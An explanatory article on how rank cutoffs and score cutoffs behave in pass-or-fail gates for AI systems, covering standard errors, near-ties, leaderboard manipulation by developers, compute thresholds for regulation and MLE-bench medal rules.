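# Rank cutoffs and score cutoffs in pass-or-fail decisions, and what near-ties do to them

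## Scores, ranks and cutoffs

A gate is a rule that turns a measured result into a pass or a fail. Universities use gates to admit students, licensing boards to let people into a profession, competitions to award medals, and AI companies to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. Most gates take one of two forms. A score cutoff is a fixed score, such as 80% of the questions right, and any result at or above it passes. A rank cutoff is a position in an ordering, such as the top three or the top 10%, and a result passes if it ranks at least that high in the reference field, the set of entrants it is ranked against. Much of the time the two forms agree, since high scores bring high ranks. But when several results lie close together near the cutoff, the choice of form or a single lucky guess can decide who passes.

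Suppose six AI systems, A to F, take the same 500-question test. A rank cutoff passes the top three, and a score cutoff passes every system that answers at least 400 questions (80%) correctly.

| System | Right answers | Score | Rank | Top three | At least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 86.0% | 1 | pass | pass |
| B | 417 | 83.4% | 2 | pass | pass |
| C | 405 | 81.0% | 3 | pass | pass |
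| D | 404 | 80.8% | 4 | fail | pass |
| E | 403 | 80.6% | 5 | fail | pass |
| F | 370 | 74.0% | 6 | fail | fail |

C takes third place and passes the first gate, while D, with one fewer right answer, fails it. C, D and E all pass the second gate, by five, four and three questions. The distance between a result and the cutoff is its margin, so C's margin over 80% is five questions, or 1.0 percentage point. D's 500 answers are the same in both columns, so its outcome changes only because the rule does.

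### What a rank leaves out

A rank shows the order of entries but not the gaps between them. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) defines an entry's rank as the number of entries, including itself, whose values are no higher than its own. By that definition C has rank 4 of 6, while counting from the top, as contests do, puts C third. Both methods use only comparisons, so E's 33-question lead over F and C's one-question lead over D each count as one place.

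Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called the product of rank-ordering an ordinal scale and noted that any change that preserves the order leaves the scale intact. If every system had 200 fewer right answers, A would have 230 and F would have 170. All six would then have fewer than half the questions right, but their ranks would be the same, and A, B and C would still pass the top-three gate. Stevens also warned that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal, and here the largest step is 33 times the smallest.

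A score preserves distance exactly when it is used to count right answers, but only approximately when it is used to measure skill. A score of 405 is one right answer more than 404, but some questions are harder than others, so 33 more right answers need not mean 33 equal steps of ability. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were really ordinal in this sense.

A percentile expresses a rank as a percentage of the reference field, but methods of calculating it differ. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines the percentile rank as the percentage of scores below the given one. Three of the six systems scored below C, so its percentile rank is 50. According to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test producer, the most common method adds half the percentage of entrants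 with exactly the same score, C included, which raises C to 58; some users add the full percentage, which raises it to 67. In a field of thousands with few ties, these methods give nearly the same result. In this field of six, a cutoff at the 60th percentile would pass C only under the third method.

Percentiles also distort the distances between scores. ETS warns that the step from the 90th to the 95th percentile nearly always represents a larger difference in performance than the step from the 45th to the 55th, although the second spans twice as many percentile points. This happens because scores usually cluster in the middle. On a bell-shaped distribution, the first step covers about 0.36 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) and the second about 0.25. A small change in score near the middle can therefore move an entrant past many others.

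### Relative and absolute standards

The top-three gate applies a relative standard, since a system passes by doing better than others. The 80% gate applies an absolute standard, so all six systems could pass, or none. The psychologist Robert Glaser gave this distinction its usual names in 1963. He called measures that depend on a relative standard norm-referenced and measures that depend on "an absolute standard of quality" criterion-referenced, in a passage quoted in *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013).

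Glaser came to the idea after ranking students stopped being useful, according to *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD by James Popham, who helped develop the field. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees. Comparing each trainee with earlier ones worked well because the military wanted the best applicants for a limited number of openings. Later he worked on programmed instruction, teaching materials that their makers revised until nearly every student learned the content. Scores then bunched up near the top of the scale, so ranks separated one near-perfect score from another and gave teachers almost no information.

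Popham's example is a student who gets 90% of the words right on a spelling test. That student may be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how the comparison group did. The percentile doesn't show whether the student can spell the words. Popham also insisted that the labels describe how a score is interpreted, not the test itself, since one set of answers can be interpreted both ways, as the answers to the 500 questions are here.

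Measurement specialists disagree about whether a cutoff is enough to make the interpretation of a score criterion-referenced. NCME lists comparison with a cut score among its examples. Fulcher and Svalberg regard that usage as a corruption, because Glaser used "criterion" to mean actual performance in real activities, such as operating machinery, and his original concept did not include cut scores. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, traced some of the confusion to Glaser himself, who wrote in his article about both absolute standards and the behaviour that defines each point on the scale. For someone setting a gate, a cutoff of 80% is absolute in the sense that no rival's result can shift it, but the claim that a system with 400 right answers can do a particular job needs its own evidence.

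That evidence is often missing for AI systems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that a model's score on a given test usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. This is a fair argument for ranks, or at least against unjustified round-number cutoffs, but a rank still doesn't measure how good the winner is.

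### Standard errors, intervals and near-ties

Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given C a somewhat different score, perhaps 398 right answers or 411, without any change in C. Miller therefore treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen population of questions. The true value is the score that a system would get over that whole population, and the standard error is the typical size of the random gap between the measured score and the true value. For a proportion $p$ of right answers on $n$ independent questions,

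$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each question contributes either 0 or 1, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of such a result. Averaging over $n$ questions divides the variance by $n$, and the square root brings the answer back into score units. For C,

$$SE_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{500}} \approx 0.0175$$

or about 1.75 percentage points, a little under nine questions. C's margin over the 80% cutoff is five questions. Because $n$ stands under a square root, halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

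A confidence interval is a range around the measured score, built by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which for C gives 77.6% to 84.4%. If testers repeatedly drew fresh sets of questions and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain C's true value. ETS cautions that the true value can lie outside such a range and that the values inside are not all equally likely. The ends of the interval are its confidence bounds. C's lower bound is below the 80% cutoff, so C would fail a gate that applies the cutoff to that bound instead of the score.

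To compare two systems one needs the standard error of their difference. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Miller gives it as

$$SE_{C-D} = \sqrt{SE_C^2 + SE_D^2}$$

which comes to about 2.5 points for C and D. C's lead is 0.2 points. A near-tie is a pair of results like this one, whose difference is small compared with the standard error of that difference. C and E, 0.4 points apart, are also in a near-tie. B leads C by 2.4 points, about one standard error, which is too much for a near-tie and far too little to settle who is better. A leads F by 12 points, nearly five standard errors, and nobody need worry about that comparison.

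The independent formula gives a somewhat too large standard error when both systems answer the same questions. A question that is hard for C is probably hard for D as well, so some of the chance variation cancels out, and Miller recommends pairing the results by working from the difference on each question. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to about 1.8. But a one-question lead is too small to be reliable even with pairing. If C and D had matched on 499 questions and differed on only one, the standard error would be 0.2 points, as large as the lead itself. Without pairing, it would take roughly 309,000 questions to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.1 points. On a new test of the same length as the present one, D would finish ahead of C nearly half the time.

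Gaps much larger than one question can also be noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for comparing language models, a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise from sample size alone. The simple formula can also understate the error, because many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 500 questions came in such groups, C's standard error would probably be higher than 1.75 points.

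C got more questions right than D, and that may be all that matters in a contest whose announced prize goes to the most right answers on these 500 questions. Sampling error matters when someone uses the result to support a claim about other questions, such as the claim that C is the more capable system, and most gates exist to support claims of that sort.

### Where the jump lies, and which way it points

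Every cutoff can turn a small difference in score into the difference between passing and failing. At the 80% cutoff, a system with 400 right answers passes and one with 399 fails, while systems with 400 and 430 get the same result. Lowering the cutoff to 78% would give C, D and E more room, but some other system may then score 389 or 390 and fail or pass by one question. The kinds of cutoff differ in where the line between passing and failing falls and in who can move it.

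With a rank cutoff, the jump lies between the last passing place and the next one, here between 405 and 404 right answers. Other entrants can move it, and so can whoever chooses the reference field. If a seventh system joined with 410 right answers, C would drop to fourth and fail, still with 405. If B withdrew, D would pass. With a score cutoff, the jump stays at 400 whoever enters, and only the body that sets the gate can move it, though the people who write the questions can shift the scores. If a harder edition of the test lowered every system's score by ten right answers, C, D and E would fall to 395, 394 and 393 and fail, while A, B and C would still be the top three. Testing bodies correct for such differences with a statistical adjustment that ETS calls equating. A gate on a confidence bound moves the jump away from the nominal cutoff by a distance that depends partly on the number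 of questions.

Cutoffs also differ in which side counts as a pass. A quality bar is a cutoff that a system must reach to pass, as with the 80% gate so far. A danger threshold is a cutoff at or above which a system needs extra safeguards, so a system passes by staying below it. Suppose the 500 questions test a skill that could help someone build a weapon, and 80% is the danger threshold. The six scores stay the same, but every verdict reverses. A to E now need the safeguards, and only F, which has the lowest score, passes.

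An unlucky draw of questions can push a good system's score below a quality bar, so that it fails, or a dangerous system's score below a danger threshold, so that it passes without the safeguards. F's score is six points below the threshold, about three standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain its pass. A system with 399 right answers would also pass, but its true value could almost as easily be above 80% as below.

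## Deciding whether the question is about position or level

A rank cutoff suits a decision about which candidates are best, and a score cutoff suits a decision about whether a candidate is good enough or, at a danger threshold, dangerous enough to need safeguards. One way to tell which cutoff a decision needs is to imagine that B had never taken the 500-question test and ask whether the right verdict on D would change. It would change if a company has room for only three systems, because B's absence would leave a place for D. It would stay the same if the company wants to know whether D can answer customers' tax questions unsupervised, or whether D could help someone build a weapon.

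### When a rank is the better choice

A rank cutoff is most clearly justified when the number of places is fixed. A company that can afford to run only three of the six systems needs exactly three passes, but the 80% cutoff gives it five. It could raise the cutoff to 81%, which only A, B and C reach, but it would have to see the scores to know that 81% passes exactly three, and it would then be choosing by rank. Glaser's bomber crews also had a fixed number of places.

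Rank cutoffs also help when a test gets harder or easier from year to year, as long as the change affects every entrant about equally. But they assume that the field is equally strong each year. A top-10% cutoff passes 10% of entrants however good they are, so in a strong year it fails people who would have passed the year before. The choice depends on whether the organisers trust the difficulty of the test or the ability of the entrants to stay the same.

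A third reason is that some results have no common scale. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, tested ten language models as data-science agents on four contests from the competition website Kaggle. One contest used AUC, a measure of how well predictions separate two groups, where higher is better, and the best median result was 0.928. Another used the typical size of the prediction error, where lower is better, and the best median result was about 8.70. Averaging 0.928 and 8.70 would be meaningless, but first place in one contest can be compared with first place in the other.

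Sometimes there is no good metric. People may find it hard to give a piece of writing a mark out of 100 but easy to pick the better of two. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared ordinary scores with rankings built from these pairwise choices. They found pairwise comparison most useful for spotting strong models where quality is hard to define, as in text generation, though ordinary scores gave more reliable rankings overall. Pairwise rankings handled near-ties poorly. When three simulated models each gave 1,000 random yes-or-no answers, all had an accuracy of 0.5, but the pairwise ranking systematically favoured one because it had taken part in more comparisons.

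### When a score is the better choice

A driving test should judge each driver against a fixed standard, regardless of how the other candidates drive. The number of licences isn't limited, and what matters is whether the driver is safe. Passing only the top three candidates would fail good drivers in a strong group and pass bad ones in a weak group.

The same holds for harm. If 80% on the 500 questions marks the point at which a system becomes dangerous, a rule that puts safeguards on the top three leaves D and E without them, although both are above the threshold. If all six systems were harmless, the rule would still burden three of them with safeguards.

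Pairwise rankings have a further weakness for gates that guard against harm, because a narrow win counts the same as an overwhelming one. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of some models' outputs. Those models fell to near the bottom under two measures of distance from the correct text, but the pairwise ranking stayed largely the same. A system that is usually a little better than its rivals but occasionally disastrous can therefore rank high, so a gate meant to prevent such disasters needs a score that counts them.

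Some decisions depend on both position and level. A company with three places can require a score of at least 80% and then take the top three of those who pass, leaving places empty if fewer than three do.

### What new entrants do to a rank

Suppose a seventh system, G, takes the test and gets 408 answers right, or 81.6%. Later an eighth, H, gets 250. C's answers stay the same throughout.

| Reference field | C's place | Top three | Top half | At least 80% |
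|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 3rd of 6 | pass | pass | pass |
| A to G | 4th of 7 | fail | fail | pass |
| A to H | 4th of 8 | fail | pass | pass |

When G enters, C loses its place under both rank cutoffs, even though G leads it by only 0.6 points, a near-tie. Even if G really were 0.6 points better, C would finish ahead on about two in five new tests. When H then enters, C passes again under the top-half rule, because a larger field has more places in its top half. A developer can therefore help its own system under a percentage cutoff by persuading weak systems to enter.

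When people vote on the answers, the results also depend on who votes. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, studied about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to their question and pick the better one. The votes covered 52 models and 116 languages. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last in a ranking based only on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of that drop may be noise, since one language family supplies far fewer votes than the whole site. Still, the top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and the rankings for particular language families.

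### Near-copies and mean win rate

On a single test, a newcomer can lower C's rank but cannot put D ahead of C, because the order of C and D depends only on their own right answers. When organisers combine several tests by rank, a newcomer can change that order. A common method is the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) give an example in which model X scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and model Y scores 12, 12 and 8. Y wins two of the tests and has the higher average. The example then adds copies of a third model that scores 9, 9 and 9, slightly worse than X on every test.

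| Model | Scores | Mean score | Win rate, X and Y only | With one copy | With two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Y | 12, 12, 8 | 10.7 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

X beats every copy on all three tests. Y beats the copies on two tests and loses to them on the third. As more copies enter, Y's win rate stays at 67% while X's rises toward 100%. With two copies, X ranks first, although neither X nor Y has changed.

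Perlitz and colleagues found a real case on the leaderboard of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a large suite of tests from Stanford. In the version they studied, the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was in the comparison. This can happen without cheating, because developers often release one model in several sizes and the largest tends to beat the smaller ones at everything. Perlitz and colleagues point out that a developer could also do it on purpose by submitting many slightly worse versions of its model.

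Entering copies of a model can also raise its rank on voting leaderboards, especially where many models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) reports simulations in which one extra copy raised some models by around eight places on average on leaderboards such as Expert, Multiturn and Coding. These models had scores close to those of several others, so a small rise in score took them past many rivals. The gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard and mostly vanished for the very best and worst models. Near-ties therefore make a rank cutoff in the middle of the field easier to manipulate than first place.

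### Training on the test

Adding copies of models doesn't change a model's mean score, which depends only on its own results, but a developer can raise that score by training the model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so that training on a test amounts to bribing one voter. For every model on two leaderboards, it calculates the smallest number of tests the developer would have to train on to bring the model to first place under different rules. The table gives the result for the median model. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks.

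| Rule for combining tests | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean depends only on the total number of points. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects has 285 points to make up. If it can gain 50 points in each of its six weakest subjects, its developer can cheat by training it on those six alone. A 50-point gain raises the mean win rate only according to how many rivals the model passes in that subject, so the developer must cheat in many more subjects under that measure.

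These figures assume that training on a test brings a perfect score and does no damage elsewhere. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the cheat, so the real numbers are probably higher. The developer of a model near the top is also more likely to cheat than the developer of the median model, since a small improvement would gain them more. With training on at most five MMLU subjects, three of the 22 models could be first under the mean score, but only one could under the mean win rate, and that must be the existing leader, which needs no training.

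The mean win rate is therefore harder to manipulate by training on the test than the mean score, but easier to manipulate by entering copies of a model. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's makers first chose the mean win rate because the tests in HELM used different metrics, then switched to the mean score in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison. Organisers can reduce the risk from copies by limiting each developer to one entry, and the risk from training by keeping the questions secret.

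Under pairwise majority, one model beats another if it does at least as well on at least half the tests. This avoids the problem of copies for any given pair, but it can produce a cycle, with X ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z and Z ahead of X, which leaves no clear top three for a top-three gate to pass. Gordienko and colleagues found a clear winner on both leaderboards, so cycles did not affect first place on either.

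### Freezing the reference field

Organisers can stop new entrants from moving a rank cutoff by permanently fixing the group that systems are ranked against. Suppose a system passes if it does at least as well as the third-best of the original six. C was third with 405 right answers, so the rank rule now works as a score cutoff of 405, or 81%. G passes with 408, C still passes, and any number of later systems could pass too. Medals for AI agents in finished Kaggle contests work in much the same way, because the human results no longer change.

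Using a frozen field sacrifices the main advantage of a rank cutoff, which is that it fixes the number of passes. It also preserves any luck in the original results. Other questions might have produced a cutoff of 398 or 411, but every later entrant has to meet the original one. That cutoff also applies only to the original questions, or to new ones that testers have equated with them.

Arena's scores are relative to a single reference model. Its statistical method predicts votes from the difference between two models' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change its predictions. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site fixes the scale by assigning 1,114 points to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. On this kind of scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A cutoff of 1,314 points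 is therefore a standard relative to Mixtral, even though it looks absolute. Voters should prefer a model at that cutoff to Mixtral about 76% of the time, and whether that is good enough depends on how good Mixtral is.

### Scores that are relative in disguise

Pinchuk wanted to average results over four Kaggle contests with different metrics, so he converted them with min-max normalization. If $x$ is a model's result in one contest, with the sign reversed where lower is better, then

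$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the worst and best results of any model in that contest under the same time limit. The best model gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall between them in proportion. Unlike a rank, the score keeps the relative sizes of the gaps. But both ends of the scale are other entrants' results, and Pinchuk himself notes that the scores are relative for this reason.

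Here are the six systems' normalized scores, first as they stand, then without F, and then with F back in and H added.

| System | Right answers | A to F | Without F | A to F and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 417 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| C | 405 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| D | 404 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| E | 403 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| F | 370 | 0.00 | – | 0.67 |

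A cutoff of 0.5 would pass five systems in the original field. If F withdrew, only two would pass, and C's score would drop from 0.58 to 0.07. If H joined instead, even F would pass. Whether most of the systems pass therefore depends on the weakest entrant, which has no chance of passing itself.

The other entrants' results can change a model's normalized score a lot. In Pinchuk's contest on predicting which bank customers will leave, the best median AUC at the longest time limit was 0.928, and one weak model had 0.813. If that was the lowest result, a model with 0.920 would get a normalized score of 0.93. If the weak model had not taken part and 0.920 had been the lowest result, the same model would have scored 0. The method can still be used to compare ten models with one another, as Pinchuk did, but it would be a poor basis for a rule such as "deploy any model that scores at least 0.8".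 Before setting a score cutoff, it is worth checking whether the score can be calculated without the other entrants' results.

### Absolute and relative compute thresholds

Regulators face the same choice when they decide which AI models need extra oversight. Many use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act puts additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that includes models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a relatively easy one to measure.

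The Act's figure is a score cutoff, since no other developer's training run affects whether a model is above it. But people often describe such figures by where they stand relative to the field. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes $10^{26}$ as above the frontier, $10^{25}$ as at the frontier and $10^{24}$ as below it. A regulator who picks a number on that basis is relying on the field as it stood at the time, and this field changes quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that, by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above $10^{25}$ and two were already above $10^{26}$.

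Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to other models. For example, a regulator could look up the largest existing training run every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the cutoff would be $5 \times 10^{24}$, and a model trained with $7 \times 10^{24}$ would need oversight even though it is below the EU's figure. If a later run took $5 \times 10^{26}$, the cutoff would rise to $5 \times 10^{25}$. A new model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ would then fall below the relative cutoff but still be above the EU's figure.

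Their forecasts show how differently the two kinds of threshold behave. The table gives the median forecast, with a 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
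| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the third counts only new models, so they are not directly comparable. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's makes the comparison fairer. This gives about 32 new models passing $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026 and about 48 in 2028, compared with a steady 15 or so a year under the relative rule.

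Part of that steadiness comes from the way Kumar and Manning built their forecast. They projected total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year, set aside a share for training released models, and divided that share among models according to their size relative to the year's largest. They assumed that the division seen from 2017 to 2023 would continue. If the largest run and the total grow together, the number of models close to the largest hardly changes. The historical counts are less steady, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the year's largest from 2020 to 2023. All four counts fall inside the forecasting model's 90% intervals, which are wide. The database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the median forecasts are probably somewhat low. Not every model above $10^{25}$ would fall under EU law.

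A rank cutoff appeals to a regulator with a fixed staff because it keeps the number of models covered steady, just as having three places to fill calls for a top-three rule. Safety is another reason to watch the frontier, since the largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. But Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. If $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is enough to train a model that can help build a weapon, that model is no safer after a competitor trains a bigger one. The same objection applies to company safety rules that depend on what competitors do.

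The relative rule could also miss increasingly capable models as training methods improve, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability while the relative cutoff keeps rising. Efficiency gains still weaken a fixed cutoff of $10^{25}$, but it doesn't rise. It creates a growing workload, which officials can manage by easing the duties on less risky models or by changing the threshold, as the EU AI Office has the power to do.

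## Testing a rank cutoff for near-ties: Kaggle medals for AI agents

How much a small change in score matters at a rank cutoff depends on how crowded the field is there. Suppose $N$ entrants take a test, and let $f(s)$ be the density of scores at $s$, which is the share of entrants per unit of score around that point. A share of roughly $f(s) \times d$ then lies between $s$ and $s + d$, so an entrant whose score rises from $s$ by a small amount $d$ moves up by about

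$$\Delta\text{rank} \approx N \times f(s) \times d$$

places. In a field of 1,000 with bell-shaped scores and a standard deviation of 10 points, an extra half point is worth about 20 places in the middle, 9 near the top-10% cutoff and one near the top-1% cutoff. The formula assumes a smooth spread of scores, so it breaks down when the field is tiny or many entrants have the same score.

When more entrants score near the cutoff, more verdicts are also in doubt. If every score has a standard error of 1.75 points, as C's does, about 61 of the 1,000 entrants are within one standard error of the cutoff for the top 10%, which has only 100 places. A score cutoff at the same point would leave just as many in doubt, but whoever sets a score cutoff can use earlier results to avoid crowded scores, while a rank cutoff falls wherever the places run out.

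### The chance that C and D swap places

In the six-system example, the rank cutoff falls where the scores are closest, with only one question separating C from D and D from E.

To estimate how often D would beat C on a fresh test, suppose that their measured scores, 81.0% and 80.8%, are also their true values. Over many new sets of 500 questions, C's lead would vary around 0.2 points with a standard error of 2.49 points. D finishes ahead when the lead drops below zero, so

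$$P(\text{D ahead}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{-0.2}{2.49}\right) \approx 0.47$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. The two would tie on about 3% of tests, and the 47% includes half of those ties. The first test may also have been lucky for one of them, and allowing for that brings the figure to about 48%. E would beat C about 44% of the time. Even B would lose to C on about one fresh test in six.

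These figures treat the two systems' errors as independent. If the systems tend to miss the same questions, a paired comparison makes the lead less noisy, because only questions that exactly one system gets right affect it. With $m$ such questions, the standard error of the lead is about $\sqrt{m}$ questions. C and D would have about 155 such questions out of 500 if their results were independent, but only about 77 if the results had a correlation of 0.5, which would reduce the standard error from 12.4 questions to 8.8.

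Pairing of this strength cuts C's chance of beating B from 16% to 8%, but D's chance of beating C only falls from 47% to 45%. Averaging over repeated answers can help further when a model's answers vary between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions in which pairing leaves a standard error of about 4 points and averaging reduces it to 1 or 2.

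Gaps too small to trust are common on real leaderboards. In *evalci*'s re-analysis of a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How MLE-bench awards medals

Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals to the top teams in its contests. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built *MLE-bench*, which uses 75 finished contests to test how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. They suggested that the results could help measure autonomy under AI companies' safety frameworks. An agent has up to 24 hours to train a model on a contest's data and submit its predictions. It then gets whatever medal its score would have earned on the final human leaderboard, which stays fixed.

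| Medal | 0–99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 or more teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10 + 0.2% | top 10 + 0.2% |

The cutoffs vary with the number of teams so that a medal represents a similar achievement in each contest. In contests with 250 to 999 teams, the bronze cutoff is 100th place, which covers the top 40% of teams in the smallest of these contests and the top 10% in the largest. The benchmark's main score is the share of attempts that win any medal, so every attempt passes or fails at the bronze cutoff.

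In 2024 the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, a program that has a model write, run and revise code. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. In the same program, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts (standard error 0.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% (standard error 1.8 points), a near-tie given those errors.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 16 of 22 contests (72.7%) for an agent built on GPT-6 Sol. This isn't directly comparable with 16.9%, because the 22 contests are the easiest of the 75. The agent also saw the benchmark's score after each of up to 100 attempts, and its best attempt counted, whereas Chan and colleagues let agents check only whether a submission was valid. In earlier experiments cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing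 the final submission by its test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

The benchmark also loses some of the benefit of pairing. Kaggle often keeps a contest's test set private, in which case Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new one. The agent's score and the human cutoff then come from different examples, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets can affect whether the agent gets a medal. They expect the scores to be comparable, "especially on average", but this is more reassuring for a mean over 75 contests than for a single medal. In a contest on identifying birds from sound, the agent's test set has only 64 recordings.

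### Crowded and sparse leaderboards

*MLZero* (2025) lists the medal cutoffs in score units. The table shows them for three contests, along with the number of teams in each, which comes from *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Entrants had to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, which online comments are toxic, and which aerial photographs show a cactus. All three contests are scored by AUC. For two groups, AUC is the share of pairs, with one member from each group, that the predictions put in the right order.

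| Contest | Teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Median team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests | 462 | 0.9791 | 0.7648 | 0.6921 | 0.5996 |
| Toxic comments | 4,539 | 0.9874 | 0.9867 | 0.9864 | 0.9808 |
| Aerial cactus | 1,221 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9991 |

In the pizza contest, about 90 places separate the gold and bronze cutoffs, spread over 0.287 of AUC. In the toxic-comment contest, about 434 places separate them, spread over 0.001. A gain of 0.0001 therefore corresponds to about 43 places in the toxic-comment contest and 0.03 of a place in the pizza contest, a ratio of roughly 1,400. The toxic-comment contest has ten times as many teams, and the remaining factor of 140 comes from how closely their scores are packed. An agent that misses bronze by 0.0003 is about a tenth of a place short in the pizza contest, but could be more than 100 places short in the toxic-comment contest.

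The cactus contest is an extreme case. Of its 1,221 teams, 150 have a perfect score. Bronze goes to the top 10%, or about 122 places. The perfect teams fill them all, so every medal requires a score of exactly 1.0 and an agent wins either gold or no medal. A submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal, although it puts only four in every 100,000 pairs in the wrong order. Ko and colleagues place it at the 87.7th percentile, the same as a perfect submission, because neither beats any of the 150 perfect teams.

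### Medal counts for six agents

Ko and colleagues trained a small language model to predict what a program will print without running it, which lets an agent screen ideas with little compute. They compared AIDE without these predictions against five policies for using them. Each of the six agents had three eight-hour runs on each of 17 easier MLE-bench contests, which gave 306 submissions. The mean percentile below is the average share of leaderboard entries that a submission beats, with an invalid submission counting as zero.

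| Agent | Golds (of 51) | Any medal | Invalid | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base AIDE | 6 | 11 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Sequential | 6 | 11 | 5 | 41.1 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 4 | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 3 | 11 | 2 | 47.2 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 9 | 6 | 39.5 |
| UCB | 5 | 11 | 6 | 45.1 |

Base AIDE's gold rate is twice Fusion's, 11.8% against 5.9%, but its mean percentile is about 10 points lower. The two tie on medals, MLE-bench's headline measure, with 11 each, as do Sequential and UCB. If only the top agent passed, it would be Pairwise when ranked by medals and Fusion when ranked by mean percentile.

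The gold counts depend on very few results. One contest, on detecting insults in online comments, supplies 17 of the 31 golds. It had only 50 teams, so gold means the top five, and 17 of the 18 submissions got there. Nearly every agent won three golds in it, so it is almost no help in telling which agent is better. Without it, Base AIDE leads Fusion by three golds to one. No agent won gold in 12 of the 17 contests, and no agent won any medal in nine. With 51 submissions per agent, one lucky run adds about 2 percentage points to an agent's gold rate.

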